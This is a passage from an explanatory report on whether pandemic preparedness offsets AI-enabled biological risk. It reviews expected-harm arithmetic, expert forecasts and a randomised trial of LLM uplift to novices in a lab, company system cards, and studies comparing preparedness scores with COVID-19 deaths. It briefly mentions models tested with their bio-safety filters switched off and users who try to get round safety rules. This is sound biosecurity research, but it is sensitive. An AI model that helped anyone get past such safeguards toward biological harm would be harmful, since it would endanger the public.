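# Does existing pandemic preparedness reduce AI-enabled biological risk?

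## What would it mean for preparedness to reduce this risk?

Pandemic preparedness consists of the plans, institutions, stockpiles, laboratories and staff that countries keep ready to prevent, detect and respond to large outbreaks of disease. Most of it developed in response to natural threats such as influenza. Governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) now also treat it as protection against outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose, including any that artificial intelligence (AI) might help someone cause.

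Preparedness begins with prevention, which includes the rules and inspections that keep dangerous organisms inside laboratories and the control of animal diseases that could spread to people. Surveillance is the search for early signs of an outbreak through reports from doctors, tests of wastewater and, increasingly, metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Specialists call methods like this pathogen-agnostic because they don't require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for. Laboratories then have to confirm what the signal is, and test thousands of samples a day if the outbreak grows.

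The rest of preparedness is response. Medical countermeasures are the tests, vaccines and drugs used against a disease, and an international goal, the 100 Days Mission, is to have them ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Until they arrive, governments depend on non-pharmaceutical interventions (distancing, masks, isolation, border controls), stockpiles of protective equipment, and hospitals with spare beds and staff. Someone also has to decide when to use these measures. Gavi's chief executive sat in Pakistan's cabinet during COVID-19 and led Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, through the 2024 mpox emergency. Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* draws on both episodes to argue that a response comes in time only if the people involved have rehearsed it.

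### The risk and the assumption

AI-enabled biological risk is the expected harm from deliberate or accidental outbreaks that AI systems made more likely or more severe. AI's contribution is called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure uplift by giving comparable groups the same task and letting only one group use the AI system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends repeatable trials of this sort against meaningful baselines. People in this field worry most about an outbreak of an engineered pathogen, a disease-causing organism that people have deliberately altered, but AI could also raise the risk from unaltered organisms.

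In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) describe a baseline of biological risk that exists without AI: natural disease, laboratory accidents and older forms of deliberate misuse. They attribute at least 7 million reported deaths to COVID-19 and cite an International Monetary Fund estimate of about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Countries therefore have good reason to prepare for pandemics, however much AI adds to the risk.

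The assumption under test is that pandemic preparedness would also reduce the harm from an AI-assisted attack. A Taipei Times editorial (2024) argued that countries should strengthen their pandemic defences so that anyone who gets past other safeguards "cannot cause extensive damage". *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) calls "the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know" the cornerstone of defence against biological risk from AI, and adds a few AI-specific measures. Gavi's chief executive goes further, writing that, for public health, whether a pathogen is man-made "may ultimately be irrelevant". United States policy reflects much the same idea. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) describes American biodefence as an "all hazards" strategy, which uses common capabilities against both natural and deliberate threats. Nabi thinks that AI has invalidated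 the reasoning behind that strategy.

The editorial calls for stronger defences, and Gavi's chief executive warns that the funding for them is collapsing. Both are arguing for preparedness that countries ought to have. People can easily move from that argument to the more comfortable belief that a country with a good health system is already protected, but that belief needs its own evidence.

### Expected harm

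Risk analysts commonly break the danger from an attack into factors and multiply them:

expected harm = probability of an attempt × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The result is an average over many possible years, most of which would have no attack. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk similarly, as expected annual consequences. For accidents, the first two factors merge into one, the probability that a dangerous organism escapes and begins to spread.

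If an attempt "succeeds" when an outbreak begins to spread among people, preparedness acts mainly on the last factor. Surveillance, vaccines, hospital beds and masks affect how many people fall ill and how many of them die once infections have begun. Laboratory security is an exception because it makes an attempt harder to begin or complete, and official measures of preparedness include it. The definition of success is partly a matter of convention. If it meant a large epidemic instead of a first chain of infections, quick containment would count under the second factor, and the product would be the same.

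Preparedness might also reduce the first factor through deterrence, because an attacker who expects little effect has less reason to try. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base their whole strategy on reducing adversaries' confidence that an attack would succeed or spread. The possibility of deterrence exposes a weakness in the formula, which makes the three factors look as if they can be estimated separately. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of biological threats for treating terrorists' decisions as random events, independent of an attack's possible consequences. People who plan attacks do think about consequences. The formula is still useful for tracking what a defence changes, as long as one remembers that a change in one factor can affect another.

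### Lowering the level and offsetting a rise

"Preparedness reduces AI-enabled biological risk" can mean either that existing preparedness lowers harm compared with having none, or that it offsets a rise in probability caused by AI. The first claim can be true while the second is false, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that a country has no preparedness, the probability of an attempted attack is 1 in 100 each year, 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, and a successful attack kills 1 million people. Expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that preparedness prevents 40% of the deaths in any outbreak, and that AI then triples the probability of an attempt.

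| Expected deaths a year | No preparedness | Preparedness that cuts harm by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 600 |
| After AI triples the probability | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Increase | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Increase as a multiple | 3× | 3× |

In this example, preparedness saves 400 lives a year before AI and 1,200 afterwards, so the rise in risk strengthens the case for it. But the risk still triples with or without preparedness, because a defence that cuts harm by a fixed share lowers the figures before and after AI by the same proportion. The prepared country's original 600 deaths a year already reflect a 40% reduction. To return to that figure after AI, it would need to prevent 80% of deaths, because the harm that remains after an attack would have to fall to a third of what it was. In general, if AI multiplies the probability of an attack by k, the remaining harm has to be divided by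 k to keep the risk the same.

If AI raised the probability by only half, the prepared country's expected deaths would rise from 600 to 900 a year. That is still fewer than the 1,000 the unprepared country faced before AI, so one could say that preparedness had more than made up for AI. But that comparison is again about the first claim, since AI would still have raised the prepared country's own risk by half.

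The share of deaths that preparedness prevents may not stay fixed, and it could fall or rise. If AI-enabled outbreaks were harder to contain, so that the same preparations prevented only 20% of deaths, expected harm in the prepared country would rise fourfold, from 600 to 2,400, a larger proportional rise than in its unprepared neighbour. If preparedness deterred some attackers, so that attempts there only doubled, expected harm would be 1,200. Existing preparedness can therefore offset part of a rise only if it discourages attempts or works better against the new outbreaks than it did against the old ones. Forecasters disagree widely about how large a rise to expect.

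### How outbreaks grow and how people count the dead

Whether a defence does prevent a fixed share of harm depends a good deal on speed. Early in an outbreak each infected person infects several others, and the total grows by multiplication. The doubling time is the time in which the number of infections doubles while an outbreak grows. With N0 infections at the start and a doubling time of d days, the number after t days is

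N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

An outbreak that begins with 100 infections and doubles every 5 days will reach 6,400 infections after 30 days. If it doubles every 10 days, it will reach 800. A health service that needs 30 days to respond therefore faces an outbreak eight times as large in the first case, with the same staff and the same plan. Preparedness can help by shortening the response time, or by lengthening the doubling time so that the outbreak grows less with each day of delay. In the faster outbreak, responding on day 20 instead of day 30 means facing 1,600 infections, a quarter as many. These figures assume unchecked growth, so they are too high once people change their behaviour or fewer people remain susceptible.

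Severity is measured separately, by the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. If 200,000 people catch a disease and 1,000 of them die, the ratio is 0.5%. Deaths are roughly the number of infections multiplied by this ratio, so a country can save lives by preventing infections, treating the sick better, or both.

A country that tests few people for a disease will record few deaths from it. Excess mortality avoids this problem by counting deaths above the number expected from earlier years, whatever their recorded cause. If a region would normally see 10,000 deaths in a winter and sees 11,500, its excess mortality is 1,500. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared reported COVID-19 infections and deaths with modelled totals and linked better preparedness to more complete counts. A well-prepared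 country may therefore look worse than an unprepared one in the official figures partly because it records more of its COVID-19 deaths.

### Scores and evidence

Most figures on how prepared countries are come from two instruments. The first is the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to handle biological threats. Researchers answer its 171 questions using public information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the index with the research firm Economist Impact, and published editions in 2019 and 2021.

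WHO's *Joint External Evaluation (JEE)* page describes the JEE as a voluntary review of a country's capacity to prevent, detect and rapidly respond to public health risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The third edition of WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas, and 116 countries had completed a review under the earlier editions by the end of May 2022. According to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, the evaluators come from a WHO roster and from outside the country under review. The GHS Index, by contrast, does not need a country's invitation, so it covers all countries. Both instruments measure capacity, but it is disputed whether the capacity they measure led to fewer deaths from COVID-19.

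Researchers have no engineered pandemic to study. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) called for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective", which implies that they were not yet so. The available evidence is indirect. COVID-19 is the one recent severe pandemic, and it tested nearly every country at once, which allows statistical comparison between them. But it was a single pathogen, and the countries also differed in population age, wealth and many other factors that affect who dies.

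Exercises and models provide some of the missing evidence. At the Munich Security Conference, NTI took participants through a scenario in which a fictional extremist group used AI tools to engineer a virus that caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* concludes that the world isn't ready for such an event. An exercise like this can reveal that officials don't know who is in charge, or that a plan depends on supplies nobody has ordered. The 60 million deaths are part of the script, so they aren't evidence of how many people a real attack would kill. Mathematical models have a similar limit because their results depend on the doubling time and infection-fatality ratio the modeller chooses.

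Almost all the evidence in these sources concerns the last factor in the formula, the harm if an attempt succeeds. There is no comparable record for the probability of an attempt or the probability that it succeeds, so estimates rely on uplift trials, intelligence and expert forecasts. The evidence about harm also has to carry over from natural outbreaks to deliberate ones, and Kaelber, who would build the defence around familiar viruses, disagrees with Nabi on this point.

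## How does AI change the threat that preparedness has to meet?

Two kinds of AI system could affect biological risk. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language, so they can explain a method or help someone work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are more specialised. Scientists train them on data such as protein and DNA sequences to predict how biological molecules behave and to propose new ones, mostly in the search for medicines and vaccines. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on each separately. The worry is that LLMs would spread knowledge experts already have and that design tools would help someone make something new. Developers can also connect an LLM to design tools, so the division isn't clean.

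If LLMs enable more people to use existing methods, a health system might face outbreaks of known diseases more often. Its tests, vaccines and clinical experience would still apply, but it would have less time between emergencies to restock and to rest its staff. In a more severe outbreak, with a shorter doubling time or a higher infection-fatality ratio, the same delay in responding would lead to more deaths, and hospitals planned around past epidemics would fill sooner. An outbreak could also be unfamiliar without being especially severe. Doctors would then have no earlier cases to guide them, and laboratories might need to develop a test before anyone could count the sick.

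### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of expert opinion on LLMs and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). The survey included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of them with expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that LLMs had reached a particular capability.

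The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in virology experiments, and several other AI capabilities raised it by a similar amount. If the annual figure stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and about 14% at the higher rate. The institute describes the generalists' results as similar, so the fivefold rise doesn't seem to come from specialists being unusually anxious about their own field.

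Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. It is probably too hasty to treat 1.5% as the experts' current forecast just because the scenario's condition has been met. The scenario placed the result in early 2026, and forecasters who expected it years later might well have taken such an early success as a sign that AI was also ahead in other ways, including ways that matter more in a laboratory than on a test.

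The study also gives a figure of 0.4%, for a separate scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, and lowered it to 0.4% on two conditions: that AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against users who try to get round their safety rules, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Because the abstract mentions the 0.4% shortly after the 1.5%, readers could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point. The safeguards act before an outbreak begins, so the fall to 0.4% is not evidence about hospitals, vaccines or surveillance.

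### A trial with novices

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that the practical benefit to novices remained unclear. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 to test this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no AI. In the other, 77 people could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off. Both groups worked in a supplied laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people who assessed their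 work didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of laboratory tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to succeed. At the lower rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

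Other results lean slightly the other way. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLM access could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. LLM users also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend without a significant advantage, which seems fair. But on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more didn't do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

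The trial could mislead in either direction. Participants had a working laboratory and its materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so even a success would not have shown that someone could do such work alone. But they had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and the models they used are now more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and recommends running them every six months.

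The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would succeed. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were too high, but much closer to the result than the virologists' 30% and 40%.

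The same people gave a median forecast of 0.3% for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including from a laboratory accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This panel was different from the one in the July 2025 study, but it answered after o3 had passed the virology threshold, and its forecast was no higher than the earlier experts' baseline. That is another reason not to treat 1.5% as the current view.

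After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their risk forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial would change the forecasts. If 25% of LLM users succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk, presumably because the forecasters thought other obstacles would remain. They didn't expect a gain that large soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of LLM users would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

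Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. I would hesitate to trust any forecast that infers AI's usefulness in the lab directly from its test scores.

### What the 2026 evaluations add

In tests on computers, LLMs now clearly help novices with biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with LLMs outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on tasks that were relevant to security and didn't require handling samples.

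AI companies publish their own judgements in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI applied this classification as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in that family as High, including the smallest.

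Anthropic has two thresholds, which roughly follow the distinction between known and new threats. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare expert talent that novel weapons require. It also placed its next model, Mythos 5.2, released in November, below the second threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new system card's finding that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas are new. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have changed it.

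These judgements and the Active Site trial address different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. The companies are deciding whether a model might be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and it makes sense to do that before anyone has proof. They also assess what a model can do without those safeguards, whereas most people get a restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, and that organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A system card is therefore some evidence that current models could help more than those of mid-2025 did, but it doesn't give a success rate to compare with the trial's 5.2% and 6.6%.

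### A model of the lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to turn results like these into a probability. The model covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It has six parameters: how many people have a given level of education, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. The values come from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

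Righetti estimates that the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% a year without advanced AI help. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus by 10 percentage points and helps them produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. The number of capable people then grows about elevenfold, but the probability grows only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes that a graduate is much less likely to try than a specialist with a doctorate in laboratory biology. The figures assume no further safeguards.

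These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them, so the top of the first range is higher than the central estimate of the second. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

| Forecast | Assumed AI capability | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it | Rise |
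|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5× |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | LLM users succeed five times as often in a trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | About 2× |
| Righetti | 10 points more graduates able to make a virus, plus planning help | 0.15% | 1.0% | About 7× |
| Righetti's reviewers | As above | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6× |

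The rows don't describe the same event, since Righetti's includes only lone attackers and the others include accidents and states. Their shared weakness is that each rise depends on a condition. The first condition has been met, but it is the furthest from practical work. Active Site's trial found nothing like the gains that the other rows assume. Righetti, who was also a senior author of that trial, was describing a threshold that future systems might cross. A system card that says a model could "meaningfully help" doesn't establish that graduates have gained 10 percentage points.

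### The sceptics' case

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the evidence didn't support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. Their main argument is that getting information is only an early step in an attack. Someone with correct instructions still needs hands-on skill, equipment, materials and a way to release the result, and an LLM supplies few of these. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

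They also found the studies weak. An early study that reported alarming results had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. A RAND study of 45 people and an OpenAI study of 100 included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from LLMs. On design tools, they pointed out that even the best programs for predicting protein structure left out a good deal of physics and chemistry, and that scientists had trouble using the predictions in drug development.

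Part of Peppin and colleagues' review is out of date, because the studies it covers tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far behind those of late 2026. In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature, which makes the review's doubts about design tools less convincing. But the Stanford researchers were specialists with a laboratory, and their result doesn't show that someone without their expertise and facilities could do the same.

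The argument about hands-on skill has held up better, because most participants in the Active Site trial failed with or without AI, which is support the earlier studies couldn't provide. But far more novices than expected succeeded at one task, including more than half of those without an LLM. The researchers had thought it would be difficult because people traditionally learn the skills for it from a mentor. This result counts against the argument, since it suggests that some hands-on skills may be easier to learn alone than they seem.

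The limits on supply are harder to assess. Active Site provided the materials, so its trial can't show how hard they are to obtain. The forecasters seem to think supply is a real obstacle but one that depends on policy, since mandatory screening by suppliers was one of the two measures that brought their estimate down to 0.4%. The small number of capable people is reassuring only while it stays small. If scarce expertise has kept attacks rare, a technology that spreads expertise even slowly is worth worrying about.

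A small trial that finds no significant benefit doesn't show that there is none, and the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate would still be a large effect. There is also some evidence that people are trying to use AI to help with biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five potential attempts to use its models in ways that could support such weapons. Anthropic did not regard these as evidence of an imminent threat.

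I think the sceptics were right that nobody had shown a large practical effect, and that is still true for novices in a laboratory. Their stronger conclusion, that the concern itself lacked support, is harder to defend now that the companies' own assessments have changed so much.

### More frequent, more severe or less familiar?

The evidence best supports an increase in the frequency of attacks. Righetti's main estimate shows this most clearly because the model treats frequency and severity separately. AI changes how many people could make a virus and how many would try, so the entire rise in estimated risk comes from more attacks. Each attack still has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and such an epidemic still kills about 2.5 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures separate frequency and severity less clearly, since a deadlier outbreak is also more likely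 to pass 100,000 deaths, but the capabilities it asked about mostly concern help with existing laboratory methods. Anthropic's current assessment also fits, since it puts help with known weapons above its threshold and help with novel ones below. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The main danger they named was a lower barrier for less skilled people and states.

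This judgement is still based mostly on forecasts and companies' assessments, and the forecast probabilities remain low in absolute terms, usually around 1% a year or less.

The case for greater severity is more speculative. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI also helps attackers discover dangerous new viruses, but nobody has observed this scenario. The case for unfamiliar threats has slightly better support, because scientists have now used AI to design viruses that don't exist in nature. The evidence doesn't link that work to people who intend harm and could carry it out.

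## Did countries rated as better prepared lose fewer people to COVID-19?

If AI mainly makes attacks more frequent, how much preparedness limits the harm from each attack matters a good deal. The best evidence on this comes from COVID-19. Since 2020, researchers have compared countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths. The first studies found that countries with higher scores had done worse. A large study in 2022 found that the scores made no difference, and some later studies found that countries with higher scores had done better. Most of the disagreement is about how to count deaths and how to adjust for national wealth.

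### What the GHS Index measures

Nearly all of these studies use the GHS Index. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) groups the index's questions into six categories. Prevention covers antibiotic resistance, animal diseases, laboratory safety and security, oversight of dangerous research, and vaccination. Detection covers laboratories, surveillance, contact tracing and trained epidemiologists. Rapid response includes emergency plans, drills and communication with the public. The health system category includes staff, hospital beds, supplies and access to care. A fifth category, international norms, covers whether a country reports outbreaks, signs agreements with its neighbours and pays for its plans.

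The last category is the risk environment, which covers conditions largely outside a health ministry's control, such as government effectiveness, armed conflict, literacy and road quality. Each category is scored from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the six. In the 2019 edition, a panel of experts weighted some categories more heavily than others. COVID-19 left the GHS Index's developers less sure which capacities mattered most, so in 2021 they weighted all six equally. A country can therefore gain as much from stable, competent government as from its laboratories and surveillance. The latest global scores are from 2021, though the developers have since assessed 54 African countries for a separate 2026 index.

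Economist Impact warns against treating the index as "a predictive measure", because political decisions, the type of disease and luck also affect what happens. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) compares the index to an inventory of fire precautions. An inspector can count the alarms in a building without knowing whether people will leave when one goes off. That is a reasonable defence of the index as a checklist. But the assumption that a well-prepared country would suffer less in an attack is a prediction, and the scores support it only if they are related to deaths.

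Before COVID-19, there was some reason to expect that better-prepared countries would lose fewer people. *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* (Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, 2020) compared countries' scores with deaths from communicable diseases in 2017. It adjusted for income and population and found that the proportion of people dying from such diseases was 4.8% lower for each 10 points on the index. Countries that had dealt with more than one case of SARS in 2003 also scored 13.8 points higher than others of similar wealth, which suggests that the index reflects some of what governments learn from an outbreak.

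### The early results

Early in the pandemic, countries rated as better prepared tended to report more COVID-19 deaths per person. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both ratings with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, and found correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it should be negative if better-prepared countries have fewer deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) studied the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. By 2022, when Markovic, Salom and colleagues wrote *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19*, most published studies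 had failed to find the expected relationship, and several had found the reverse.

Three biases explain much of this. Less prepared countries under-counted deaths, and the true number may sometimes have been 50 to 100 times the reported one. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Finally, the virus reached well-connected countries early, so a comparison in mid-2020 came after a severe first wave in many of them but before the first wave in other countries.

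Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between the index and COVID-19 death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom changed from positive to negative during the pandemic. It was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. All these countries had reasonably good death records, so the reversal can't be due mainly to under-counting in poor countries.

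### The *Lancet* study

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) is a much more careful comparison of 177 countries and territories, covering January 2020 to September 2021. It examines infection rates and infection-fatality ratios separately. It uses estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, which adjusts reported deaths for under-counting.

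In the first of two main stages, the researchers estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average on factors that governments can't quickly change. For infections, these were season, altitude, population density, national income and a rough measure of earlier exposure to related viruses. For the infection-fatality ratio, the factors included age, body weight, smoking, air pollution, lung disease and cancer. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in this ratio between countries. In the second stage, the researchers tested separately whether each of 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions was related to the standardised figures.

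None of the 12 preparedness indices was meaningfully associated with infections or the infection-fatality ratio. These included the overall GHS Index and JEE scores and their components for prevention, detection and response. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but also low standardised rates of infection and fatality. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high score had been neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

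They did find that infection rates were lower where more people trusted their government, or said in surveys that most people can be trusted. They calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, global infections would have been 12.9% lower (95% interval 5.7% to 17.8%). With at least Denmark's level of trust between people, they would have been 40.3% lower (24.3% to 51.4%). Denmark was at about the 75th percentile for trust.

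The 40.3% figure assumes that the association is causal, and Bollyky and colleagues say that they did not design the study to identify causes, so it is not an estimate of what a trust-building programme would achieve. Countries with little trust between people also tend to have more corruption and income inequality, either of which could affect infections in other ways. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Trusting countries vaccinated more of their people, but trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available. Trusting people may also have followed the rules more closely, but of the three factors tested, only low corruption was significantly related to how much people reduced their movements.

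Trust was also unrelated to the infection-fatality ratio, so if it reduced deaths, it did so by preventing infections rather than improving treatment.

The model's treatment of national income is a more technical reason for caution about the finding on preparedness. Income is among the factors in the first stage, so any difference that income and preparedness could both explain counts as an effect of income. Richer countries tend to have higher preparedness scores, which leaves less variation for the scores to explain in the second stage. The result is therefore good evidence that the scores did not have a large effect independent of wealth, but the method could have missed a modest one. The first-stage factors also left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

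### Comparing excess deaths at the same ages

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, took a simpler approach. They used excess deaths, again from IHME, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and compared each country's total with the number it would have lost if its people had died at American rates for their age. The result is the comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

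CMR = E / Σ (u_i × p_i)

E is the country's excess deaths, u_i is the COVID-19 death rate in the United States at age i, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country. The sum over all ages is the expected number of deaths. A ratio of 1 means the country did as well as the United States after adjusting for age, and a ratio of 2 means it lost twice as many people as expected.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States lost 0.5 of every 1,000 people under 65 and 15 of every 1,000 older people. At those rates, a country of 10 million with 1 million people over 65 would expect 4,500 deaths among younger people and 15,000 among older people, or 19,500 in all. If it had 39,000 excess deaths, its CMR would be 2. A country of the same size with only 200,000 people over 65 would expect 7,900 deaths, so 15,800 excess deaths would also give it a CMR of 2. Its crude death rate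 would be less than half the first country's, but only because its population is younger.

This adjustment reversed the direction of the correlation with the GHS Index, from 0.11 for crude excess mortality, where higher-scoring countries did slightly worse, to −0.39 for the CMR. After allowing for income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a CMR 0.21 lower, which is about 12% of the global average of 1.79. The ratios were nearly identical when calculated with the death rates of 21 other countries as the standard instead of those of the United States.

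The statistical support is weaker than the headline suggests. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. They therefore set a stricter threshold, a p-value below 0.0009 instead of the usual 0.05. The overall index narrowly missed it, with a p-value of 0.0015 after adjusting for income. Of the six categories, only the risk environment met the threshold.

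A larger problem is that the association with the overall index disappeared when they repeated the analysis with excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. The income-adjusted coefficients became 0.07 and 0.01, neither clearly different from zero. The risk environment was again the exception, remaining associated with lower mortality under all three sets of estimates.

The estimates differ most for countries with the poorest death records. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and *The Economist* depend too much on reported deaths, and they cite post-mortem studies in Africa suggesting that official counts missed about nine deaths in ten. That is a good reason to distrust the official counts, but it doesn't establish that IHME's figures are right. Where a country registers few of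 its deaths, all three groups have to predict the total from other facts about the country. If a model predicts more deaths in countries with weak institutions, its estimates will correlate somewhat with an index that measures weak institutions because of how the model is built.

Three of the paper's eight authors worked for NTI, which sponsors the index, and two of the eight, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, wrote the report on its 2021 edition. The paper declares no competing interests. Readers might reasonably have wanted that declaration to mention the connection, although the affiliations are on the first page and the authors published the results that went against them. Rose and colleagues' earlier study also came from the organisations that made the index.

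### National income

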